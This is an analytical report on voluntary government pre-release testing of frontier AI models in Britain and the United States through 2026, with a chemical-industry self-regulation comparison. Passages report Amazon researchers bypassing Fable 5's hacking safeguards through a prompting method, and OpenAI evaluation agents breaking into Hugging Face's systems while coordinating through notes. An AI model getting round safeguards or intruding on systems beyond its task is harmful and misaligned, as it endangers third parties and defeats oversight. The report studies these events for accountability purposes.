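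The main evidence in the program's favor concerns accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in the hospital. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimates that membership prevented 2.99 such accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69.3 percent. But members had more accidents than non-members, 1.59 per 100 plants a year compared with 1.12, according to the same researchers' slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* The large benefit comes from an estimate that members' plants would have had 4.31 accidents without the program, nearly four times the rate at other plants. Hazardous plants were more likely to be in the program, but a gap that wide depends heavily on the statistical correction. The result is also significant only at the 10 percent level, and matching members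 with similar non-members gave a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The program probably did prevent accidents, though perhaps far fewer than the larger estimate implies.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran explain the different results for accidents and pollution by who bears the cost. An accident leaves the company with legal claims and higher insurance premiums, and managers can prevent many accidents by focusing more on safety. Cutting pollution requires expensive equipment, and the law did not restrict several of the chemicals in the emissions data. The programme seems to have helped where companies already had a reason to act. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a developer counts only its own losses when deciding whether to take a test.

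King and Lenox had hoped outside verification would fix the program, and the association made third-party certification mandatory from 2005. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions (*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*). Li, Khanna and Vidovic found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years (*The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*).

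These results show that an outside check is not enough by itself, possibly because of what the checkers examine. Nash reports that under the optional verification the association introduced in 1994, visitors confirmed that a company had, for example, a written plan for transport accidents, but did not assess whether the plan worked. The company owned the visitors' report and decided who could read it. If the mandatory certification was similar, a company could pass it without polluting any less.

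### Bad joiners and bad decliners

Responsible Care benefited its members even though it did not reduce their pollution. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that the harm one company's accident did to others in the industry grew after a major crisis and shrank after the program began. This protection is worth most to the companies most exposed to that harm.

Suppose that membership is worth 12 to a dirty company, which expects lawsuits, and 4 to a clean one, and that joining costs 5. Only the dirty company joins. Now suppose that an inspector catches dirty members half the time and that expulsion costs them 20. The dirty company's expected gain from joining is

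0.5 × 12 − 0.5 × 20 − 5 = −9

so it stays out. Membership has now become evidence of a good record, and if this raises its value to the clean company above 5, the clean company joins. The inspection has reversed the selection. Without it the scheme attracts bad joiners, poor performers that want the label. With it the scheme has bad decliners, poor performers that stay away because they expect to fail.

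Staying out is a bad sign only if the scheme really tests its members. Lenox describes some companies outside Responsible Care as "loners", which controlled their pollution without the program and might have damaged their reputations by joining a group with dirtier members. An investor would have been wrong to treat every non-member as a polluter.

An unpublished government test has features of both kinds of scheme. The testers look for flaws, as their work with OpenAI and Anthropic showed. But if they keep the results secret, as the American center has lately done, customers learn at most that the developer took part, which tells them about as much as a Responsible Care membership did. A developer with a dangerous model can mention the test without being publicly embarrassed by the result. Its incentives are closer to those of a dirty chemical company in the 1990s than to those of a distributor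 facing an audit. The main difference is that officials learn what the testers found, so a developer that expects them to respond with new rules or canceled contracts still has a reason to decline.

Participants with poor safety do less harm in a testing scheme than they did in Responsible Care, because testers may find a dangerous model's problem in time for the developer to fix it. They do harm when customers mistake participation for a good result. Publishing the results would correct that mistake, but secrecy attracts developers with something to hide, so a government that wants to examine the riskiest models may prefer not to publish.

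Even if a government published the results, it might struggle to reward developers for taking part. In *Government Clubs*, a study of the Environmental Protection Agency's voluntary programs, Coglianese and Nash argue that the agency can offer businesses little because rewarding those it also regulates is politically risky. They predict low participation in all but the most inconsequential programs.

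### Limits of the comparison

King and Lenox could find a pattern among 1,500 firms because the peculiarities of individual companies largely averaged out. Only a handful of companies develop frontier models, so one chief executive's distrust of a government can change the overall pattern. The chemical data also included non-members, because the law required them to report their emissions too. When an AI developer declines a test, there is usually no comparable measurement of its model.

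Annual pollution is also much easier to study than rare disasters. The accident study covered 304 accidents in 23,780 yearly observations of plants, and its estimates were still uncertain. If frontier developers made 30 major releases a year, it would take nearly 800 years to collect as many observations. Average performance may also matter less in AI, because a single release could cause most of the harm.

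The American nuclear power industry is closer to frontier AI in the number of companies and the kind of danger. King and Lenox cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who judged that the industry's self-regulatory body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. But the institute's members competed less with one another than AI developers do, and a government regulator backed it. The institute twice gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission its assessment of a member, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown.

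## Britain's access to models, 2023 to early 2026

Unlike the nuclear institute, which had a regulator's backing, Britain's AI testers at first relied only on the companies' promises. In May 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, Google's London-based AI company, in Downing Street. All three agreed to let the government test their newest models before release. In June Sunak announced the agreement as "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes".

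Officials had not yet decided what this meant in practice. According to a January 2025 account in TIME, they first asked for the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The companies refused to hand over their most valuable property, partly because other governments would then ask for the same. The officials dropped the request once they realized they could run their tests through a chat interface.

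British officials also feared that company staff might watch the tests and adjust a model to pass them. The companies agreed to keep no logs, and the testers agreed to keep classified information out of the models. A tester might ask about a harmless virus, reasoning that a model that could give expert help with it could do the same with a dangerous one. Throughout these talks, officials thought keeping the companies friendly was more important than pressing for more, because they had no other way to get the models.

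### The Bletchley statement

On 2 November 2023, at the Bletchley Park summit, Sunak announced a "landmark agreement" between governments and companies on "testing the safety of new AI models before they are released" (Sunak, 2023, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*). Perrigo pointed out the same day that Sunak had not explained how, if at all, this differed from the June promise (Perrigo, 2023, *U.K.’s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress*).

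The written version is *Safety Testing* (2023), an unsigned summary that the UK government published as chair of the meeting. Its listed participants are ten countries, the European Union, and Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. The list is uncertain, since Pinsent Masons' *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit* names the same companies except xAI.

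The participants "recognised the importance" of collaborating to test the next generation of models for national security, safety and societal risks. They stated that tests "should be conducted before and after those models are deployed". The statement does not commit any company to giving a model to a particular tester, and it does not specify how long tests should last or what happens after a bad result.

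The statement also leaves Britain's role unclear. It describes governments as responsible for ensuring that outsiders test models "developed within their countries", working with other governments as appropriate. For OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, that seems to mean the US government. Britain could still rely on a sentence that preserves each government's duty to protect its citizens from models deployed in its territory.

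Six days after the speech, Sunak's representative for the summit, Matt Clifford, described a much firmer deal to MPs. In the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), he said the companies had agreed to work with governments on testing the next generation of models before releasing them, which he expected to happen in 2024. He said OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 when it had no significant rival, but that every month of testing would now be a month without customers.

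Clifford thought testers should get a model in whatever form the public would. They could test a chatbot through a chat window, but would need the full model if the developer planned to publish it. He also said that Britain had always meant to limit the testing session to "like-minded" countries, which excluded China. His reason was that Chinese companies did not serve customers abroad and Western ones did not serve customers in China. That is no longer true, because companies around the world now use Chinese open-weight models.

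### Who gave access in 2024

The companies' doubts became public within three months, when the Financial Times reported in February 2024 that they wanted to know how long the tests would take and what would happen if the institute found a fault. According to a summary in China Daily, people close to the companies noted that the companies had no legal duty to change or delay a product. MSPoweruser's *Tech giants like Microsoft, OpenAI want clearer rules for AI models* relayed the government's reply that it would share its findings and expect developers to act on any risks before launch, though the government had no rule to stop a company that ignored them.

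These questions were reasonable, because a company choosing a launch date needs to know whether a test will last days or weeks, and the institute did not publish its estimates until that autumn.

Google DeepMind was the first to give access. The institute tested DeepMind's Gemini Ultra model before release, and two people with knowledge of the work told TIME that the testers found no significant new risks.

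In spring 2024 Politico reported that Google DeepMind was still the only company to have shared models with the institute before release. According to a newsletter summary by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all failed to do so. Microsoft was not listed in either group, although it had been among the companies asking questions in February. Anthropic had released Claude 3, which the newsletter called the most powerful model available to the public, without leaving time for the British testers. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Others in the industry worried about leaks of trade secrets and slower releases.

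Meta's spokesperson argued that an American company should only have to follow American rules. The Bletchley statement gives this some support, but in the spring of 2024 those rules did not include a government test, so an American developer that declined the British test had none at home to take instead. President Biden's October 2023 order required developers of potentially dangerous models to share the results of their own safety tests. The American institute did not sign its first access agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, until August 2024.

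The UK AI Security Institute was also concerned that companies might face different demands from several national testers. In May 2024 its chair, Ian Hogarth, wrote in *Our fourth progress report* (2024) that a network of institutes could share the work and make it simpler for companies to deal with many countries. He reported "real engagement" from the leading companies on testing before release, and said the institute had completed such tests on one frontier model, which he did not name. His account is compatible with Politico's, since one company had allowed testing while the others were still in talks.

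OpenAI and Anthropic both gave the institute access later in 2024. In the documents they published with o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they said the institute had tested the models before launch. *Our First Year*, by Ilott, then the institute's director, and Leung, then its chief technology officer, reports that the institute had tested 16 models by November 2024. At least three of those tests came before release, so as many as 13 may have come after.

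Anthropic submitted a stronger model within months of declining, which a company hiding a dangerous model would be unlikely to do. The practical obstacles had also shrunk. The responsible department employed one AI researcher when Hogarth arrived in June 2023, and the institute had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024. Clark's complaint that testing was hard to arrange therefore fits the evidence better than concealment does. OpenAI declined to comment in February 2024, so its early reluctance is harder to explain.

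### Whether the companies broke a promise

In May 2024 the Commons science committee asked the government to say which models it had tested before release, what it had found, and whether any developer had refused to make changes. It also wanted ministers to name any developer that had refused access, which would contravene the "reported agreement" at Bletchley, according to Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*. The committee had questioned Clifford in person but still did not treat the terms of that agreement as established.

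In January 2025, the government replied that it was still working to secure access agreements, according to a summary by the law firm Wiggin. The access agreements would put into effect the landmark agreement that Sunak had announced fourteen months earlier.

There is a good case that the companies broke a commitment. Sunak described the agreement publicly while the companies' leaders were at the summit, and his representative gave Parliament a stronger version of it. When Politico asked Anthropic and Meta why they had not kept the commitment, neither denied making one. Clark said testing was difficult, and Meta's spokesperson said the request came from the wrong country.

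One defense of the companies is that the commitment was too loose to break, as some readers of the Center for AI Safety newsletter argued in their replies. One reader suspected that the agreement consisted only of the statement from the testing session, which contains no specific commitments. Another concluded that the companies had probably violated the spirit of a verbal agreement, but no concrete written commitment. A developer could also dispute which models counted as the "next generation". Clifford expected them to cost 10 to 100 times as much as GPT-4, which was rumored to have cost about $60 million, so Anthropic might have said that Claude 3 did not qualify.

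The written record supports the defense, but three of the companies fell short of what Sunak and Clifford told the public. The charge is stronger against OpenAI and Anthropic than against Meta, because the chief executives of the first two had also promised access in Downing Street. Still, nobody had published the terms, so outsiders in 2024 had little basis for treating a missed test as a sign of bad faith.

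### Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, Google, OpenAI and 14 other companies gave governments a more specific promise, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to report publicly on their models' capabilities and risks, and to explain whether and how outsiders such as government institutes had taken part in testing.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, its name for a system card. It said the model beat rivals on industry benchmarks by "meaningful margins". On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product, said the release was "experimental". She said Google had already run safety tests and would publish the card at the production launch, after collecting feedback from a limited release. But days earlier Google had opened the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

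Google published a short model card 22 days after the release. On 28 April it replaced the card with a 17-page version, which reported "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. The new card mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them.

The public learned about the British test only in late August, when a cross-party group of 60 parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google told TIME that it had shared the model with UK AISI only after the March release. It gave no date, so outsiders cannot tell how long people had been using the model before the testers received it. In a general statement to the press, Google said that its models undergo safety checks "as part of our development process", including by UK AISI, and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". Nolan (2025) also quoted this statement in *British lawmakers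 accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*. A reader who saw only the statement could easily have concluded that the government test came before the release.

In their open letter, published by the campaign group PauseAI, the parliamentarians objected to the late and thin model card and to Google's refusal to confirm whether government bodies had tested the model. They called this "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". They asked Google to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, to name the agencies and other outsiders that test each model and give the dates of their tests, and to define deployment as the moment a model becomes publicly accessible.

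A government test in April could count as testing "before release" if deployment means the production launch, but not if it means public access. The letter's definition, public access, makes more sense for the risks the institute studies, because a hacker can use an experimental model as easily as a finished one. Google's argument would hold for a trial with a few thousand users, but not for a release to everyone with a free account.

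Google's conduct was harder to defend on disclosure than on access. The Bletchley statement set no deadline for handing over a model, but at Seoul the company had promised to explain the role of outside testers. It explained the British government's role only after five months and a public complaint.

Other developers also published safety information late, in little detail or not at all. OpenAI's safety report on its Deep Research tool came 22 days after the tool's release in February 2025, the same delay as Google's first card. OpenAI published no report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". By late August xAI had published nothing on the safety of Grok 4, released in July, and critics found Meta's model card for Llama 4 as thin as Google's. PauseAI's British director said the group had focused on Google because DeepMind is based in London. However, these lapses concern what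 companies told the public, and a company can submit a model to the institute without publishing anything about it.

Google gave the institute access to its next major model, Gemini 3, before releasing it in late 2025, according to a parliamentary question about its rivals two months later. The change followed the letter, but there is no evidence that the letter caused it. Google had also shared Gemini Ultra in advance, so Gemini 2.5 Pro may have been the exception. The most likely reason is haste, since Google said when it opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to free users that it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap".

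### The January 2026 answer

On 2 January 2026 a parliamentarian asked whether UK AISI had received the latest frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before their release, as it had received Gemini 3. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied on 14 January that the government "does not give a running commentary" on which models it tests or can access. He cited "commercial and security sensitivities" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) and added that the institute aims to publish results where it can.

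Confirming a test before a model's release could reveal a company's plans to its rivals. That is a much weaker reason for secrecy once the model is on sale, and the question concerned models that were already public. Another likely reason is that naming the companies that had submitted models would expose those that had not. The institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had told TIME a year earlier that it wanted to preserve its relationships with the companies, and he thought this was hard to avoid under a purely voluntary system.

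The refusal means that outsiders cannot count the developers that declined testing. They can count the tests that companies mention, journalists uncover or the institute chooses to publish, but a developer that declined can still go unnoticed, like the managers with bad news in Dye's model.

In October 2025 Narayan said that the institute had tested more than 30 models since November 2023, some before and some after deployment (answer in Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence: Testing*). That is about 15 a year, much the same pace as in its first year. The best-documented cases of testing before release by that date were Gemini Ultra, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1, ChatGPT Agent, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, though for some of these the public account covers only the safeguards. These six are a fifth of 30, but the real share tested before release could be much higher. The total also does not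 measure coverage, because it leaves out the models that the institute wanted to test but did not get.

A 2026 article from CEPA, a think tank, lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as having agreed to share models before deployment. This settles Microsoft's position, which had been unclear in 2024, but the list does not include Meta or xAI.

Narayan said more in May 2026, when he told the Commons that the institute had engaged with "all the frontier companies" before they deployed their models, including Anthropic over its first Mythos model. His claim covers more companies than CEPA's list if Meta and xAI count as frontier companies, but "engaged" could mean either a meeting or a test. Anthropic later withheld a newer version, Mythos 5.1, from the institute.

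In the same session, which Westminster Brief reproduces, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds complained that the institute's pre-release analysis of models had not stopped xAI's Grok from producing more than 3 million sexualized images. Narayan answered that many of the images were illegal and that the government would enforce the law. He did not say whether the institute had tested Grok before its release.

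## The United States: from two developers to a national testing framework

The American government, unlike the British, announces each developer that signs an access agreement, but it reveals little about the tests that follow. For 20 months, the only announced signatories were OpenAI and Anthropic. Their August 2024 agreements gave the government access to major new models before and after public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The agreements were memoranda of understanding with no legal force (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*), so a developer could withhold a model from testing without breaching a contract.

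On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST said the center had also renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the government's AI Action Plan and directives from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, but did not describe the new terms. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, a spokesperson said only that both partnerships continued under updated memoranda.

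CAISI had already completed its 40 or more evaluations when it announced the new agreements, so OpenAI and Anthropic probably supplied many of the models. CAISI didn't need an agreement to evaluate others. For example, it had published an evaluation of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that releases open-weight models.

The newcomers had a reason to sign that was unrelated to how safe their models were. Their agreements came a day after reports that the administration was considering pre-clearance of new models. Talks must have begun before those reports, and Anthropic's account of its own talks suggests that officials had been working on new arrangements with at least one developer since about late April. A developer that expects the government to ask for its models soon has little to lose by offering them first. That motive would attract careful and careless developers alike. Meta was now the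 only large American developer without an agreement.

### xAI before and after it joined

xAI had the weakest record of safety reporting among the five. *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) reported that the model came out without a system card. The company later published its first card and a Risk Management Framework. An online critique, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, objected to one of the framework's conditions for deploying a model, a dishonesty rate below 50 percent on the MASK benchmark.

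xAI's reporting improved before it joined the American scheme. Its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) describes pre-deployment safety tests covering the potential for abuse, worrying tendencies, and dual-use capabilities. A card for Grok 4.20 followed in April 2026, a month before the agreement. Since xAI already tested its own models, the agreement could mainly add an outside check.

By July 2026, SpaceX had bought xAI, which now traded as SpaceXAI. The company released Grok 4.5 that month, two months after the agreement. Park pointed out in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6* that the model launched without a model card, but SpaceXAI published one within a week. The *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) reports results on hacking and biology, and it credits outside firms with several of the coding and office-work scores. Neither its table of contents nor that of SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026),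 published in August, lists a section on government testing.

CAISI may have tested both models without either side saying so, since the agreements do not require disclosure. A developer with a good result would normally want credit for it, as OpenAI and Anthropic have, so the silence is slight evidence that no test took place. But CAISI does not certify models, so SpaceXAI may have seen little to advertise. Since joining, the company has not visibly changed what it tells the public about outside testing.

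### The executive order of June 2026

On its first day in office, the Trump administration rescinded a Biden-era requirement that developers share safety test results with the government. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order inviting developers to share their models. According to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026), the White House had postponed a nearly identical draft in late May after inviting AI executives.

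The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency 60 days to set up the scheme. Officials first had to build a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, then choose a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models meet it, after consulting other officials. CAISI's parent agency only advises on the scheme's design.

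A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, reportedly down from 90 in earlier drafts. The developer and the government can also choose "trusted partners" together, such as companies that run critical infrastructure, to receive the model early and use it to strengthen their defenses. These partners receive the model after the government's access period, so the public may have to wait longer.

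The last clause of that section rules out using it to create a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, and the order contains no penalty for staying out. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, advised that a developer that stays out might still find it harder to win government contracts or become a trusted partner. That risk matters mostly to developers that sell to the government.

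The benchmark covers only hacking. A model that was exceptionally good at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking would not receive the label, and its developer would need the separate CAISI agreement to get it tested.

### What happens when the developer has to ask

Because the developer starts the process, the government depends on the developer to judge whether its model is dangerous enough to review. Suppose five developers each have a model that would score 80 on the secret benchmark, and the threshold is 75. Each developer estimates its model's score with an independent, normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 5, and asks for a review only if the estimate is at least 75. Each then has a 16 percent chance of wrongly not asking for a review, and the chance that at least one of the five models goes unreviewed is 58 percent.

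The developers that most underestimate their models are the ones that stay away, as in the unilateralist's curse. Secrecy makes such mistakes more likely because developers cannot see the questions or the threshold. If secrecy doubled the standard deviation to 10, the chance that at least one model goes unreviewed would rise to 84 percent.

Developers could avoid most of this error by asking officials early. If each asked whenever its estimate reached 65, the chance of a missed model would be below 1 percent with the smaller error and about 29 percent with the larger one. Whether they do so depends on how burdensome it is to ask. The law firm Wilson Sonsini points out that officials face no deadline for answering and have to share their assessments only "as appropriate", and that developers have little means of contesting the label. A developer with a launch date therefore has reason not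 to ask about a borderline model.

The same firm notes that the order does not cover how the government might obtain a model from a developer that declines. The president could still demand information from companies on national security grounds, as the Biden administration did under the Defense Production Act. The administration that issued the order soon showed that it had another way to stop a release.

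### The June export controls

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organizations that would use it for defense. Three days later Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring it to get a license before exporting either model or giving any foreign person access, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

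The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around Fable 5's safeguards. The seriousness of this is disputed. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a method of prompting the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit the flaw. Less capable models, including one from a Chinese developer, found the same vulnerabilities when Anthropic gave them the same tasks, and every model it tried could also produce the demonstration code. Anthropic concluded that the method allowed only routine defensive work that its safeguards blocked as a precaution.

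Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that the administration blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" for the controls. It described a workaround, found by Amazon and five other companies, that gave access to the more advanced model's full hacking abilities. Amazon would not discuss what it had told officials. The public evidence favors Anthropic's account, but nearly all of it comes from Anthropic.

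The legal basis was also new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. In three published opinions, the department had also advised companies that using cloud software remotely is not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. If courts agree that Commerce exceeded its powers, the government will lose its quickest way to stop a release.

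Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* raised the possibility that officials had singled Anthropic out, because the Department of War had designated the company a supply chain risk in February. That suspicion weakened somewhat two weeks later, when the government also restricted OpenAI, though with a request rather than the order it gave Anthropic.

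On 26 June Commerce exempted certain trusted partners from the license requirement for Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on Fable 5. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also refused more harmless coding requests. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

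Anthropic also offered the government more than its existing agreement apparently provided. For models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, it promised expanded early access to the models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside the testers, and computing power for the testers' research. It called for binding rules that would apply equally to all frontier developers.

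### OpenAI's limited release

OpenAI had been showing its next model, GPT-5.6, to officials for about a month when two White House offices asked it to limit the launch. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before its release. On 26 June, OpenAI opened the model to about 20 companies that the government had approved. According to Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026), OpenAI supplied the names and officials gave feedback.

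OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary but did not want the process to become the "long-term default". In the company's own tests, the most powerful version did not cross OpenAI's highest threshold for hacking risk. The model found the beginnings of attacks on Chrome and Firefox but did not produce a working one. Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, reported that the White House cleared a wider launch after technical testing and discussions with OpenAI's executives. The general release came on 9 July.

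Neither halt resulted from the new framework, which officials had not yet finished. In Anthropic's case, the warning came from another company after the release. Anthropic had been working with the government on pre-release testing for nearly two years, but it has not said whether officials examined Fable 5 before the launch.

### The unpublished framework

A White House official told Semafor that the administration had finished the framework by its 1 August deadline. On 4 August officials presented it at the White House to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Leading developers had not seen the details before the meeting. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the government planned to show the terms only to a select group of companies. Smaller companies also attended the meeting,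 but only a handful were in the room when officials discussed the framework, according to a source cited in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026).

Most public information about the terms comes from people who spoke anonymously. The framework reportedly applies to closed models, whose parameters the developer does not release, if they have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a national security risk. Nolan's source said officials had not clearly defined either condition. Developers can submit a model for up to 30 days before release, and officials from several parts of the government will review it.

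Officials reportedly want to test models as close to launch as possible. Late testing has an advantage, because an early version may behave differently from the released product. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) complained that UK AISI had been unable to verify the final configuration of an earlier OpenAI model. But late testing leaves little time to fix any problems, and it misses risks that arise while the developer is testing or using the model internally.

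OpenAI had just provided an example of those risks, confirming in July that its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Its researchers traced the incident to early May, when agents being used to evaluate an unreleased model had trouble with their security tasks and began leaving one another notes. A review of launch-ready models would come too late to prevent such an incident. The framework reportedly requires high-security storage during the review and limits employees' access to the model, which would restrict internal deployment for those weeks but not for the months before.

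The government also told companies at the meeting that it would not, for now, ask for voluntary tests of open-weight models. This removes a burden from their developers, but some worry that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval, and they do not know whether they could submit a model for testing. An open-weight developer that wants testing to prove its model's quality may therefore be unable to get it, and outsiders could wrongly assume that the developer declined.

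Companies outside the briefing similarly had to decide whether to join a scheme without knowing its terms. Such a developer may decline because it does not know the terms, rather than because it is overconfident or wants to hide something. Publishing the rules, even with the benchmark still classified, would make a refusal more informative.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under freedom of information law and is suing for it. In September 2026 the government released 132 pages of records with nearly everything redacted. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found almost nothing in them beyond the names of two officials involved, Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, and Ethan Klein, the government's chief technology officer. The records therefore neither confirm nor contradict the reported terms.

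### Is it licensing in all but name?

Several critics think the voluntary label is misleading. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, called the government's approach a "backdoor licensing regime" built from existing legal powers. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, described it as informal licensing without consistent rules. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, argued that a developer has no room to refuse once the White House has decided its model is a security risk, according to the Chinese business report *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026).

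In response, the administration cites the clause in its order that rules out mandatory licensing. It also presents the export controls as a response to one developer's conduct and has described its approach as working with the industry. But the clause limits only its own section of the order. As Wilson Sonsini explains, it does not restrict export controls, and a model labeled "covered" for its hacking ability is a strong candidate for them.

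The threat of such controls gives a developer more reason to take a test. In the earlier example, a developer that saw a 10 percent chance of danger and stood to lose 20 declined a test that cost 5. Suppose the government would also halt a dangerous untested model, costing the developer another 40. Testing now saves an expected 6, which is 10 percent of 60, so the developer takes part. A more confident developer that sees a 2 percent chance of danger expects to save only 1.2 and still declines.

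If officials instead halted untested models at random, with a 15 percent chance however dangerous they were, even the confident developer would save 6.4 by taking the test. Arbitrary halts can therefore lead more developers to take part than predictable ones, though they would also punish developers whose models are safe. This effect depends on whether taking part protects a developer from a halt. Anthropic already had an agreement when the government halted its models, and the controls kept Fable 5 off the market for nearly three weeks. OpenAI previewed its model to officials and waited 13 days between its limited and general releases. These cases give developers some reason to consult officials before a launch, but they do not show that completing a test would prevent a halt.

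The critics' description fits GPT-5.6 well. OpenAI held back a model it considered ready for a wider launch and waited for official clearance, even though no published rule required it to. Developers that followed may have drawn the same lesson. Google announced on 21 July that it had given the government early access to 3.5 Flash Cyber.

It is less clear whether the system covers every comparable release. SpaceXAI launched Grok 4.5 in the same week that GPT-5.6 became generally available, and offered it to every user of its coding product Cursor. SpaceXAI's own card compares the models, with their usual safeguards removed, on CyberGym, a benchmark of how well a model can reproduce known software vulnerabilities. Mythos 5 scored 83.8 percent, GPT-5.6 83.6 percent and Grok 4.5 80.4 percent.

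SpaceXAI took the other developers' scores from their own reports, and known vulnerabilities are easier to exploit than undiscovered ones, so these figures may understate the gap in the most dangerous abilities. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model. Still, Grok 4.5 outscored Opus 4.8, the model to which Anthropic sends requests that Fable 5's safeguards block. Officials may have reviewed Grok 4.5 privately under the May agreement and found no reason to delay it. If they did not review it, SpaceXAI was able to release a model close to the restricted ones without any government test, two months after promising access.

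## Meta, the last large American developer without an agreement

SpaceXAI had at least promised the government access to its models before it released Grok 4.5, but Meta had made no such promise as of late June 2026. The New York Times reported that month that the Trump administration was pressing Meta by email to submit its most capable models for review. Meta's major American rivals all had agreements with CAISI by then.

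The Next Web's *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (2026) reports that the Times relied on anonymous sources and that Meta did not publicly confirm what the emails contained. But the company's response supported the Times's main point. Its spokesperson, Francis Brennan, said Meta shared the goal of American leadership in AI and expected to sign an agreement soon. Herald Business quoted him as saying the company was still working through the details. He gave no other reason for the delay in either account.

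Meta was 22 months behind OpenAI and Anthropic, but Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had signed only seven weeks earlier, and a slow negotiation could explain a gap that short. The Next Web called Meta "the last holdout", which makes the company sound more unusual than it was.

The missing agreement mattered more than it would have a year earlier, because Meta had changed how it released its best models. Anyone, including government testers, can download its Llama models. Muse Spark, which Meta released in April 2026 as the first model from its new Superintelligence Labs, was closed. Meta initially offered it only in its own products, without an API that would let outside programmers connect their software to it. Without Meta's help, a government tester could do little more than type questions into the public chatbot with every safeguard on.

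### Meta's own tests

On 8 April Meta published its Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which updated an earlier set of rules for deciding whether a model is safe to release. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) explains that the framework covers chemical and biological weapons, hacking and loss of control, and applies to both open and closed models. A model is "high risk" if its abilities could substantially contribute to one of the framework's catastrophic scenarios. Meta can release such a model only if safeguards reduce the risk to "moderate or lower".

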